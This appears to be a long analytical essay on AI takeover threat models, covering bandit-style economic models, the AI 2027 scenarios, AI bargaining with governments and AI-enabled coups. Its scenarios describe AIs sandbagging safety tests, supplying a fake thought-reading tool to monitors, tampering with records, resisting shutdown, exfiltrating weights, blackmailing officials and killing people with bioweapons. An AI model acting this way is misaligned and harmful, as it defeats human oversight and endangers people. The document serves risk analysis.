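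Thompson's rival AIs each control their own territory. In practice, several AIs might draw on the same workers and power stations, which would make them more like Olson's passing bandits. Olson similarly argues that a lobby whose members earn 1% of a country's income bears only 1% of the damage it does, so it has a reason to keep taking until the country loses a hundred times what the lobby gains. An AI with a 1% stake in human output would have the same reason to take too much. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models AI and human populations under natural selection, starts from the related possibility that a line of AI systems could depend on people for its reproduction and still gain no competitive advantage from helping them.

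### Growing rich within the law

In Thompson's model, an AI that rules never trades, because he assumes that honest trade brings in less than it can take from even a plundered population. The model also leaves out the resources and risk involved in gaining power. That risk is central to Barnett's view that AIs could do well by selling their services, since an AI that tried and failed to seize power could lose everything.

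Adding this risk can change the answer even with Thompson's ranking of the gains. Suppose that an attempt to seize power has a 30% chance of success and that an AI that fails gets nothing. If ruling and taxing is worth 6 per period, the attempt is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. A patient AI would then do better to trade honestly if trade brings in 1.9, which is still less than the 2 left after a plunder. If the chance of success rises to 40%, the attempt is worth 2.4, and seizing power becomes the better choice. An AI might therefore trade honestly for years, then try to seize power when its chances improved.

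The AI might not need to rule the world to get much of what it wants. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace argues that an AI with unusual values could do better by spreading them a little, through writing or daily conversations with billions of people, than by risking everything for a small chance of total control. Gaining 1% of the world's power might, on average, bring it about 1% of the future. Grace thinks such AIs would be easier to notice than ones that hide and wait, but that they could change human values a great deal before any AI was able to take over.

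An AI can't now legally own what it earns. Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this makes conflict more likely. Under current law, they say, people and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disempower or destroy the other whatever the other does, even though both would gain from peace. They propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. The two sides could then make many small trades that benefit both, and each would have something to lose by attacking.

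As Mohseni points out, these trades restrain the AI only while they are worth more to it than breaking the law, and they lose their value as it stops needing people. *AGI and war*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point about countries. The United States gains more from trading with Mexico than it would from conquering it, because much of what Mexico offers is its people's work, and forcing people to work is difficult and wasteful. If AI made human work cheap, people would live mainly off their property, which is much easier to steal. Barnett expects AIs to protect property anyway, because each would fear becoming the next target. That fear could protect property among many AIs of similar strength, but it would protect human property less well if the AIs could agree to rob only humans.

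An AI could also gain power legally, by succeeding in business. If it came to own most of a country's power stations and chip factories, ministers might no longer be able to refuse it anything. They would have lost control much as they would if the AI had captured a ministry, even though it had deceived nobody.

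## AI 2027 and the capture of a company and its government

Thompson's model begins after the AI has won. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed published story of how an AI might win from inside while it still needs people. In the "race" ending, one of two, an AI captures the company that built it and then the United States government. About two and a half years later, when its robots can do the work it still needed people for, it kills nearly everybody.

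### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, published a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him a year later, and he left in mid-2024 after a dispute that newspapers covered. He then founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean, who worked on computing power and security; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

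They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, then discarded the result and started over many times. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, such as timing and whether the AI would be misaligned. They filled in the rest with details they knew were improbable. He recalled giving the AI's particular goals perhaps a 10 or 20% chance.

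When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was 2028, and he later pushed it back to about 2030. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an earlier milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August, the scenario's authors judged that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

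### An AI that runs the laboratory

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it work at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain fears Chinese spies, so it puts Agent-4, a superb hacker, in charge of cybersecurity. The staff can barely follow what Agent-4 does. Its training mainly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check. It ends up wanting to advance AI research and treating its rules as a nuisance.

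Agent-4 does not try to escape. Lifland explains that the leading companies own most of the chips, so a runaway copy would soon fall behind the systems still inside those companies, if nobody caught it first. By staying, Agent-4 can gain influence over the company and later over the officials who depend on the company. He thinks escape would make more sense for an AI that couldn't pass its goals on to its replacement. Agent-4 has a good chance of passing on its goals because OpenBrain has asked it to design the next system, Agent-5.

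People outside OpenBrain can use a cheaper, weaker model, but hardly any of them know that Agent-4 exists. At this stage, OpenBrain could still easily undo the arrangement by switching Agent-4 off and going back to Agent-3, but it would lose most or all of its two-month lead over DeepCent, its Chinese rival.

### Warning signs and a vote

When OpenBrain's safety researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some tests of alignment research, as if Agent-4 had been trying to do badly. Probes that look for patterns inside the network also suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks.

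Neither finding is proof. The probes often give false alarms, and Agent-4 has to think about deception for its safety research. The team has also deliberately built deceptive models and shown that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or correct them. That is a good reason to distrust a clean test result, but it doesn't establish that Agent-4 is deceptive. AI 2027 says a real company might well catch nothing.

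In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The memo is the best evidence outsiders ever get, and they get it when the AI has captured only parts of one company.

A joint committee of company and government representatives then decides whether to keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers want to stop. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could let China take the lead. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 carries on more carefully.

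In the other ending, two members vote differently and the same committee decides 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that the copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside experts, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research. The copies can't agree on a story and tell contradictory lies, so the company shuts Agent-4 down.

The researchers in the race ending could have run the same interrogation if they had had time. But Lifland doesn't consider the slower ending safe. He says its characters get luckier than they should and never have enough time to be confident in their new system. Lifland and his coauthors tried to write a good ending with a much longer delay, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic.

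### An adviser that decides against a coup

Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to pursue a single goal, making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027. Older models are supposed to monitor it, but Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, so the company leaves most of the monitoring to the outclassed Agent-2. Agent-5 also supplies a tool for reading its own thoughts. The tool gives correct answers in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's intentions are harmless. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

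By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and most people with access do so for hours a day. Anyone who refuses falls behind rivals who use it. Agent-5 slants its advice and arranges small exchanges of favours between politicians. It breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out, perhaps to blackmail a stubborn official.

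Agent-5 could plausibly stage an open coup that month, but it decides against one because people have nuclear weapons and far more physical power than it does, and could probably still "pull the plug". A delay of a few years hardly reduces what it can eventually get from space, so in the terms of Thompson's model, its discount factor is very close to 1. Its dependence on people therefore gives it reason to prefer capture, both because they could stop it and because it still needs their factories.

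In AI 2027, the public sees a good winter, with a booming economy and friendlier politics. A few people notice that, in its advice, Agent-5 tends to play down arguments for anything that would weaken it, but others dismiss them as conspiracy theorists. The government and OpenBrain had agreed months earlier on an emergency shutdown system for the data centres. To use it now, an official would have to conclude that Agent-5, a trusted adviser, was lying, and much of the official's evidence would come from Agent-5.

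### Robot factories, then the killing

During 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. Displaced workers move there for very high pay. Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct them in detail as they build each factory. Cotra and Lee discussed much the same arrangement, but in the scenario it lasts only until the workers have built their replacements.

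By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. If output then doubled every year, they would make about 32 million more by mid-2030. That is at least in the range of the tens of millions of people Cotra thinks AI needs today.

Outsiders can see the zones, the robots and the weapons being built, and people in other countries watch with horror, but they can't tell who the factories are for. The workers could in principle still strike, which would do real damage while the AI depends on them, but they have excellent wages and no particular reason to stop working.

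In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs use a peace treaty to hide a bargain with each other, and a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces both. Everyone knows by then that people would lose a fight with the machines. Leaders lead in name only, and most other people live on a generous basic income. People trust the AI more with each week that passes without trouble. Thompson's model with an end date suggests that this trust is misplaced.

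In AI 2027, Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, building around the places where people live. In mid-2030, it decides that people are too much in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. By then people no longer threaten the AI, and it kills them because they are using land it wants.

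In this story, the AI captures institutions before it destroys humanity, and the capture makes the destruction possible. Agent-5 needs the government to grant it factories and land, and the factories end its need for people. But the authors are less sure than the story suggests that the AI would then kill everyone. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Keeping people alive would slow the AI's expansion only slightly, so even a very weak concern for them might save them. If so, people could remain comfortable but powerless, as they are in the story's 2029.

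### The point of no return

People have lost long before the biological weapons appear. In his 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argued that the important date is when people who want to reduce the risk from AI can no longer do much about it. That could come years before an AI is "firmly in political control of the world". A plan that takes effect between the two dates is useless, even if it would have worked earlier.

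He gave three examples. In one, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, other groups will soon build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. In another, fairly weak AIs have spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians won't slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI isn't very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government will listen. Only the first requires an AI much more capable than those of 2026.

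Lifland places the scenario's point of no return in late 2027. *AI 2027* describes December of that year as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. The AI is not openly dominant until 2029 or 2030, so for a year or two people have already lost control while most of them think things are going well.

However, the date of the point of no return depends on whose choices are considered. The safety researchers run out of options in October, when they lose the vote. The President could still order a shutdown in December. The construction workers could halt the robot factories well into 2028, but they have no reason to and no way to agree on it without Agent-5 noticing. A point of no return is therefore partly a prediction about what people will do. If an engineer in 2028 had found firm proof that the thought-reading tool was a fake, the date might have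 turned out to be later than it seemed.

Kokotajlo also allowed that people might lose influence over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. If so, a single date for the loss is only a convenient approximation. It fits *AI 2027* fairly well because almost everything important happens within three months, but it would fit a slower story less well.

### What takes superhuman skill

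"AI 2027" deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as "a typical corporate lobbyist". That is convincing for the October vote, because the committee votes mainly out of fear of China and no AI has to persuade it of anything it doesn't already half believe. It is also fairly convincing for the special zones, since each government expects the other to build them anyway.

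Ordinary lobbying is a less convincing explanation for the change in public mood. In the summer of 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. In October many legislators call stopping AI their top priority, and in November most of the public favours negotiating with China. By the holidays the country is full of optimism. An ordinary lobbyist with an unpopular client could not bring that about in two months. The story depends on Agent-5 being so useful that officials won't give it up, and on it producing an economic boom large enough to shift public attention. Both would take superhuman ability, even if talking to senators would not.

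The technical steps are much more demanding. Agent-4 has to give Agent-5 the goals Agent-4 wants it to have, and Agent-4's human makers failed to solve the same problem when they built Agent-4. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked why Agent-4 would succeed on its first attempt. Lifland replied that it could put perhaps a thousand times as much thought into the problem as the human researchers did, and that copying goals it already has might be easier than instilling new ones. He was not certain of either point. If Agent-4 failed, Agent-5 might have no interest in protecting it, and the plan would fail.

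Agent-5 must then hide its aims from experts who are looking for them, and design factories generations ahead of any that exist. "AI 2027" assumes that the conversion to robot production goes about five times as fast as the switch to war production in the Second World War. It notes that a car factory already makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory buys its steel, chips and electricity from a large human economy, and the robot economy must eventually supply all of these itself. If this took the decade or more that Lee expects, the AI would have to keep its hold on the government through several elections.

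Critics have also attacked the pace of the earlier steps. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, as saying that a scenario like this would require AI with far more practical skill. Lifland accepts that outside critics found faults in the forecasting model behind the dates, and the group changed it. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about nine months. Lifland's own median estimate for that step is two years, and he gives a one in five chance that it takes ten years or more.

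A slower pace would give people more time to question copies of the AI and act on what they found. But it would also give officials more time to forget how to work without the AI.

AI 2027 also assumes that one company is clearly ahead. Filan suggested that with three equal companies, each AI might influence only a third of the government. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely than the clear lead he wrote into the scenario. He still suspects that the government would favour one company, and he doesn't know whether several misaligned AIs would cooperate. Aligned rival AIs could help people by checking the leading AI's work, but only if they could show that something was wrong with it. Such checks would also make it harder for someone inside a company to seize power through an AI secretly loyal to them, which AI 2027 treats as a separate danger.

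### How much of the laboratory AI runs in late 2026

The first step of the AI 2027 story has partly happened, because Anthropic's model Claude now does the kinds of jobs through which Agent-4 gains its hold on OpenBrain. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to a stock-market filing covered in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude also helps with experiments, training data, model evaluation and security audits, according to the same report.

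But code is only part of research. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February. People supervised the work Claude led, and presumably led most of the rest. In the story, by September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers can barely follow what the AI is doing.

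Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next, a task that people at OpenBrain keep doing for longer than coding. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

It is harder to tell how much all this speeds up research. In the story, AI makes progress in algorithms 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A month earlier, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the company's report that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day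 as in 2021–2024 that its researchers must already be more than twice as productive. His result depends on each line being as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. Either figure puts Anthropic near the story's 2026 and far short of its autumn of 2027, when Agent-4 makes progress about fifty times as fast.

These figures show how an AI could get the opportunity to pursue aims of its own, though they are not evidence that Claude is doing so. People still review code at Anthropic, but their reviews have become a bottleneck, so the company has a commercial reason to hand over reviewing too. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that if AI systems built their successors unaided, occasional misalignment could become more common and harder to understand, until people lost control of the systems. That resembles the path from Agent-4 to Agent-5, except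 that no AI would have to plan it.

Outsiders can see more of this than the public in the story could, because Anthropic publishes the numbers. But the company based its 26% estimate of how much AI runs the laboratory on ratings by its own models, so the estimate depends partly on the AI's own judgment.

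## An AI that bargains with governments

In AI 2027, the officials who give Agent-5 land and factories never learn whose plan they are carrying out. An AI could instead approach a government openly and offer it something valuable in return for protection. Carl Shulman described how this might work in his 2023 interview with Patel, and in early 2026 the group behind AI 2027 published a scenario in which an AI tries it. In both accounts, the AI turns to governments because it can't yet defend itself, and it can exploit their distrust of each other.

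### Why an AI would want a state behind it

Shulman says that even after AIs had taken over the servers they run on, somebody could still bomb the building. He thinks they would remain vulnerable to such attacks until they had either industry that works without people or control of human society, so he expects a takeover to begin in secret if possible.

An AI might bargain with a government if it couldn't keep its secret or had to act soon. It could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and hire people who didn't know who was paying them, but money alone would not protect it. Shulman points out that tens of billions of stolen dollars don't buy a national army. A government already has an army, along with land, power stations and the legal right to keep foreign inspectors out.

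The AI would first have to escape its developers' control. While they can still see what it does and retrain it, they would train it to stop approaching foreign leaders if they caught it doing so. Shulman thinks this oversight puts AI conspirators in an "astonishingly difficult" position, because they must keep producing work that people rate highly, including good plans for stopping AI rebellions. That is one reason his estimate of the chance of a forcible takeover, one in four or five, is not higher.

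### What it could offer and threaten

The most promising partners would be countries that are behind in AI. Shulman imagines AIs approaching North Korea, Russia or China while the United States leads, and offering the technology to catch up in exchange for workers, robots and data centres under the AIs' control. The country might not trust the AIs, but they could start by providing benefits that are easy to check.

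Rivalry between countries makes such an offer hard to refuse. If AI makes industry grow as fast as Shulman expects, a country that missed out would soon be helpless against one that didn't. A government that refuses has to worry that the leading power will go ahead anyway, or that a neighbour will accept.

The AI needs only one government to accept its offer to get started. Suppose it approaches 20 governments, and each has a 95% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the AI has a 64% chance of finding a host. If each government is 99% likely to refuse, the AI's chance falls to 18%. In practice, a government that expects another to accept has more reason to accept too. But most of the 20 would have little computing power to offer. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing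 infrastructure (cited in Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

The AI could back up its offer with threats. If it could kill most of a country's population, for example with a biological weapon, it would be negotiating much as a nuclear power does. A government might want to destroy the AI's servers as soon as it discovered them, but would hesitate if that could provoke the attack. The AI could also threaten individual leaders, or promise safety only to those who gave in.

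Patel objected that a government should accept terrible losses now rather than lose everything to the AI later. Shulman replied that leaders would be comparing certain death today with promises that might be true. Let *q* be the chance that the AI carries out its threat if the government attacks, and *r* the chance that it turns on the country later if the government gives in. If the two disasters are equally bad, the government should attack only when *q* is smaller than *r*. The AI therefore benefits from making its threats look certain and its promises reliable, and the government has little evidence about either.

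Dependence on people makes an AI's biggest threats less believable. An AI that still needs tens of millions of workers would destroy itself by killing most of humanity, as Heninger argued, so a government that knew this could assume a low *q*, unless the AI had Shulman's machines for rebuilding industry. A threat against one country or one leader is easier to believe, because the AI could carry it out and still have a workforce elsewhere. A dependent AI would therefore probably do better to threaten governments one at a time.

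### Would any government agree?

Patel wondered "what government would be stupid enough" to help an AI build a robot army. He could imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang that wanted to rent servers, but he hoped that even China or Russia would not knowingly make such a deal.

"One might hope that," Shulman said, and then listed what the AI could argue: that it had never elected the officials it was supposed to obey, that it had nothing against humanity, and that treating its partners well would require little of it. It could add threats and warn that a rival might accept first. It might also negotiate better than any politician and know its counterparts' secrets. But when Patel brought up superhuman propaganda, Shulman said that people resist persuasion and that no such tool was guaranteed to work.

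Patel himself gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who for decades convinced southern conservatives that he was their ally. They helped him rise, and as president he did the opposite of what they expected. But Johnson looked like one of them. An AI known to have escaped would have to win trust even though it had already deceived the developers who relied on it.

Shulman's reply makes it believable that a frightened government would accept, but it relies heavily on the AI being an exceptional negotiator. A government could also reach the same outcome through a series of small decisions, each of which it thought it could reverse. That takes less persuasion and is roughly what happens in the 2026 scenario.

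### The conquest of Mexico

Shulman compares this kind of takeover to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. He credits the comparison to an OpenAI employee, very probably Kokotajlo, who made it in a 2020 post for AI Impacts. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press), the historian Matthew Restall puts the Spanish share of the attackers at less than 1%. In Shulman's account, people who resented Aztec rule rallied around a small force with better weapons, and later lost their own independence.

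Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, called military takeover "a diplomatic process". Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than everybody at once. According to a commenter on the talk, the Spaniards mostly left local power structures alone in the first years after the conquest, which looks even more like institutional capture. They didn't speak the languages, so they worked through local elites and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour.

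The allies had sensible reasons for helping. The city-state of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades. It fought the Spaniards when they arrived, then joined them and provided warriors, food and shelter. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that a dominant city in Mexico usually taxed its subjects without trying to run their politics or religion. Tlaxcala's leaders expected something similar from Spain, but Spain was starting to impose much more direct rule. A government could make the same mistake with an AI by treating it as a familiar kind of strong foreign ally.

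The comparison's obvious weakness is disease. Smallpox and hunger had weakened Tenochtitlán's defenders, and readers told Kokotajlo that he had underestimated the role of disease. He replied that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well, and that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period without the help of disease. That is a reasonable defence of his claim that small forces can win. But he also suggested that disease may have helped the Spaniards dominate their allies afterwards, and a government thinking of hosting an AI should worry most about what happened to those allies.

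The Spaniards also gained control slowly. Restall writes that they were very far from controlling Mexico in 1521, and that campaigns in and around the old empire went on for another 26 years. Tlaxcala negotiated some self-government, which lasted for the rest of the century. A useful ally could evidently keep some bargaining power for decades, even against a partner that meant to rule it.

A government that hosts an AI has the servers on its own soil and could switch them off, whereas Tlaxcala had no such control over the Spaniards. Kokotajlo also knew of perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions in the Americas that found little and starved, and Cortés himself came close to disaster. The conquest is good evidence that a weak newcomer can win through alliances, but it provides very little evidence about how often that happens.

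### An AI that treats governments as hosts

The second account, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes AI 2027 by giving OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it and by having Agent-4 resist being shut down. Kokotajlo concedes that in the original slowdown ending Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", which he now finds unrealistic.

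In the new story, Agent-4 expects its developers to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The leading Chinese AI, which is also misaligned, agrees to work with it. When the safety researchers' memo leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly identifies Agent-4 as a danger, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the Chinese company freezes its copies too. By then, Agent-4 has copied itself to a few commercial data centres around the world.

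The AI now has little computing power and no protector. In November 2027 it publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough chips can run it. Then it writes to leaders in several dozen countries, telling them that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It says they needn't trust it completely, because they can watch what it does and shut it down whenever they like. It also tells leaders who might be tempted that it could help them personally.

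The United States threatens to sanction any host and expel its diplomats. It also offers 15% of its AI computing power to governments that will use Elara-3 instead and let American inspectors look for Agent-4 in their data centres. Close allies get limited votes on major decisions about AI. Many governments accept. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, because accepting would leave them dependent on the United States. The countries that refuse start by giving Agent-4 low-stakes tasks.

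That fear became easier to understand in June 2026, a few months after the scenario came out. The US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, and a British member of parliament complained that hospitals and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, Nolan reported. A former French prime minister called AI infrastructure as essential as electricity and warned that whoever controls it can unplug it. Washington relaxed the controls about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). European politicians responded by calling for European models and data centres, and nobody proposed sheltering a rogue AI. The episode is good evidence that governments resent this kind of dependence, but Agent-4's hosts would also need to believe they had no safer way out of it.

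Once inside, Agent-4 makes itself more necessary. It secretly helps criminal gangs, then helps the police stop them. It spreads anti-American stories online. As war looks more likely, frightened leaders put it in charge of targeting drones and missiles. Where they don't, it hacks the military software. It never gets into any country's nuclear command systems.

### A deal between three AIs

Agent-4 and its Chinese partner, now called Deep-2, still estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. They can't wait for better odds, because the United States has far more chips and Elara-3 will soon overtake them. In December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if American AI development continues. On Elara-3's advice, the United States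 limits its response to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure.

With no world war to exploit, Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3 and propose dividing the universe. Elara-3 would get Earth. Deep-2 would get 50% of everything else, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 the other 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House, which agrees. Other governments hear only about an arms-control treaty. To enforce the treaty, countries first switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power, at great cost to the economy. By the end of 2028, most of the world's AI chips run Consensus-1, an AI that the three AIs designed to uphold both the treaty and the secret deal.

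The deal holds, and humanity survives. Elara-3 later helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which realise too late that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have betrayed them. People settle other galaxies under a world government led by the United States, but three-quarters of space is permanently out of their reach.

The deal gives the misaligned AIs 75% of the universe, although a 10% chance of winning all of it is worth only 10% on average. Their opponents accept because they want to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefer a guaranteed 25% to a gamble on the whole. An AI with a poor chance of taking over could therefore gain a lot by credibly threatening to try.

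Whether this counts as an AI takeover depends on whose control matters. The White House keeps a say over Earth, and its own AI is on its side. Everyone else has accepted an enforcer designed partly by AIs that deceived them, and nobody can later renegotiate the division of space. Agent-4 had first considered killing or disempowering all humans, and bargaining gave it a reason not to.

The ending is probably the least reliable part. The scenario's author thinks the deal could have collapsed into world war instead, and can't easily say which outcome is more likely. He says he followed the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out. He is also more optimistic about aligning AI than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo finds the story a little too fast and too hopeful. A reader of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove they had hidden weapons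 without exposing them, and asked why other countries would sign a treaty in which America gave up its lead for no obvious reason. Another reader thought the story overestimated how readily governments would let AIs negotiate for them.

### Who would have to know

Hardly anybody in either account knowingly helps an AI take over. On Shulman's secret route, nobody knows anything is wrong. If the AIs bargain, a leader and some officials know they are dealing with an AI, but the electricians who connect its data centre needn't know. In the scenario, the leaders of more than a dozen countries and the technicians who install Agent-4 choose to run it. They know what they are running and that Washington thinks it is dangerous, but most have persuaded themselves that Washington is lying. An AI would find it far easier to recruit people to run a useful system against a foreign rival than to help it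 rule the world.

Shulman adds that an AI needs fewer allies if it makes each one stronger. He says that American forces inflicted perhaps 100 casualties for each one they suffered in the opening phases of the two Iraq wars, largely because their weapons were better aimed. A small host country with AI-guided weapons might soon be too dangerous to attack.

Rival governments would notice much of this, but might not understand it. In the scenario, American intelligence sees that China's AI has suddenly improved but doesn't know that Agent-4 is the reason. Confusion over who is responsible could be just as serious in a real crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants played the US President's top security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted completely different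 responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that if an AI was responsible, it might already have spread too far for any response to work. An AI acting through a state would be even harder to identify, because an attack by Iranian drones would look the same whether Iran or the AI had chosen the target.

One country's refusal would not stop the AI in either account. In the scenario, the two countries with most of the world's chips both shut Agent-4 down, and it finds hosts anyway. Their refusal does leave it short of computing power, which is why it settles for a deal. A small country's refusal would achieve much less unless others joined in, and they might not do so in time. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that governments needed to cooperate over models that cross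 borders, but that they negotiated too slowly during the crisis.

### Easier to detect, harder to undo

In AI 2027, Agent-5 influences officials through slanted advice, without making a proposal they could reject or report. An AI that bargains has to make a proposal, and every leader who turns it down can warn the others. It also has to show that it can deliver what it promises. A government that agrees to host it must then provide large data centres and the electricity to run them, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could look for signs of the AI on the servers, though the scenario treats it as uncertain whether a very capable AI would leave any they could trust.

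An AI's bargain with a foreign government is likely to be harder to undo than its influence inside a ministry at home. If a ministry finds out that its AI adviser has been slanting its briefings, the government can legally switch the system off, but it has no such authority over servers in another country. It can impose sanctions on the host or offer it a better deal. Bombing the data centre would mean attacking a state that may have nuclear weapons, and even a successful strike would leave copies running elsewhere.

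The host can still switch the AI off, as Agent-4 promised, but it has less and less reason to. Once the AI runs a country's air defences, switching it off would leave the country exposed to neighbours that kept theirs running. Leaders who used it against domestic opponents would have secrets to protect. If the AI has also hacked the army's software, an order to shut it down might not work. Shulman thinks a popular uprising would come too late, because an AI that controlled a government could watch people through the cameras and microphones in their phones.

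Outsiders have their best chance of replacing the AI while the host still uses it for low-stakes tasks and could easily manage without it. They need to offer a replacement that the host will trust. In the scenario, the American offer of computing power wins over many governments at this stage, but the rest turn it down because Washington could cut off that computing power too.

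## Coups carried out through AI with hidden loyalties

An AI that bargains with governments has to win over their leaders. A coup would remove those leaders, or free one of them from the control of parliament and the courts, and could leave the rest of the state working. That would suit an AI that still needed people, because power station crews, for example, could keep working. But plotters have always needed human accomplices, and this has protected governments from most people who might want to overthrow them.

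### Why coups have needed so many people

A general who wants to seize power needs soldiers to block the roads, officers to pass on his orders and civil servants to keep working for him afterwards, and any of them can refuse. Each officer also has to guess what the others will do, because joining a coup that fails can mean prison or death. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are mostly loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

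Recruiting accomplices is also dangerous. Suppose each person a plotter approaches has a 3% chance of reporting him. The chance that nobody reports him is about 5% if he needs 100 people (0.97¹⁰⁰) and about 86% if he needs only five.

This protection has often failed. Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, sometimes using just a few battalions and keeping the rest of the army from intervening. But even after a successful coup, a dictator needs enough soldiers, officials and workers to stay on his side.

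### How AI could replace the accomplices

In their Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry most about heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officers. They consider AI that is better than top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and can control robots able to replace soldiers.

A leader could fill the state with AI that openly obeys him. In one example, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if the two conflict. The head of state can then give illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. A president could similarly use obedient AI to replace civil servants who might resist or talk to the press. People would see this happening, and some would resign in protest, but that might not stop it.

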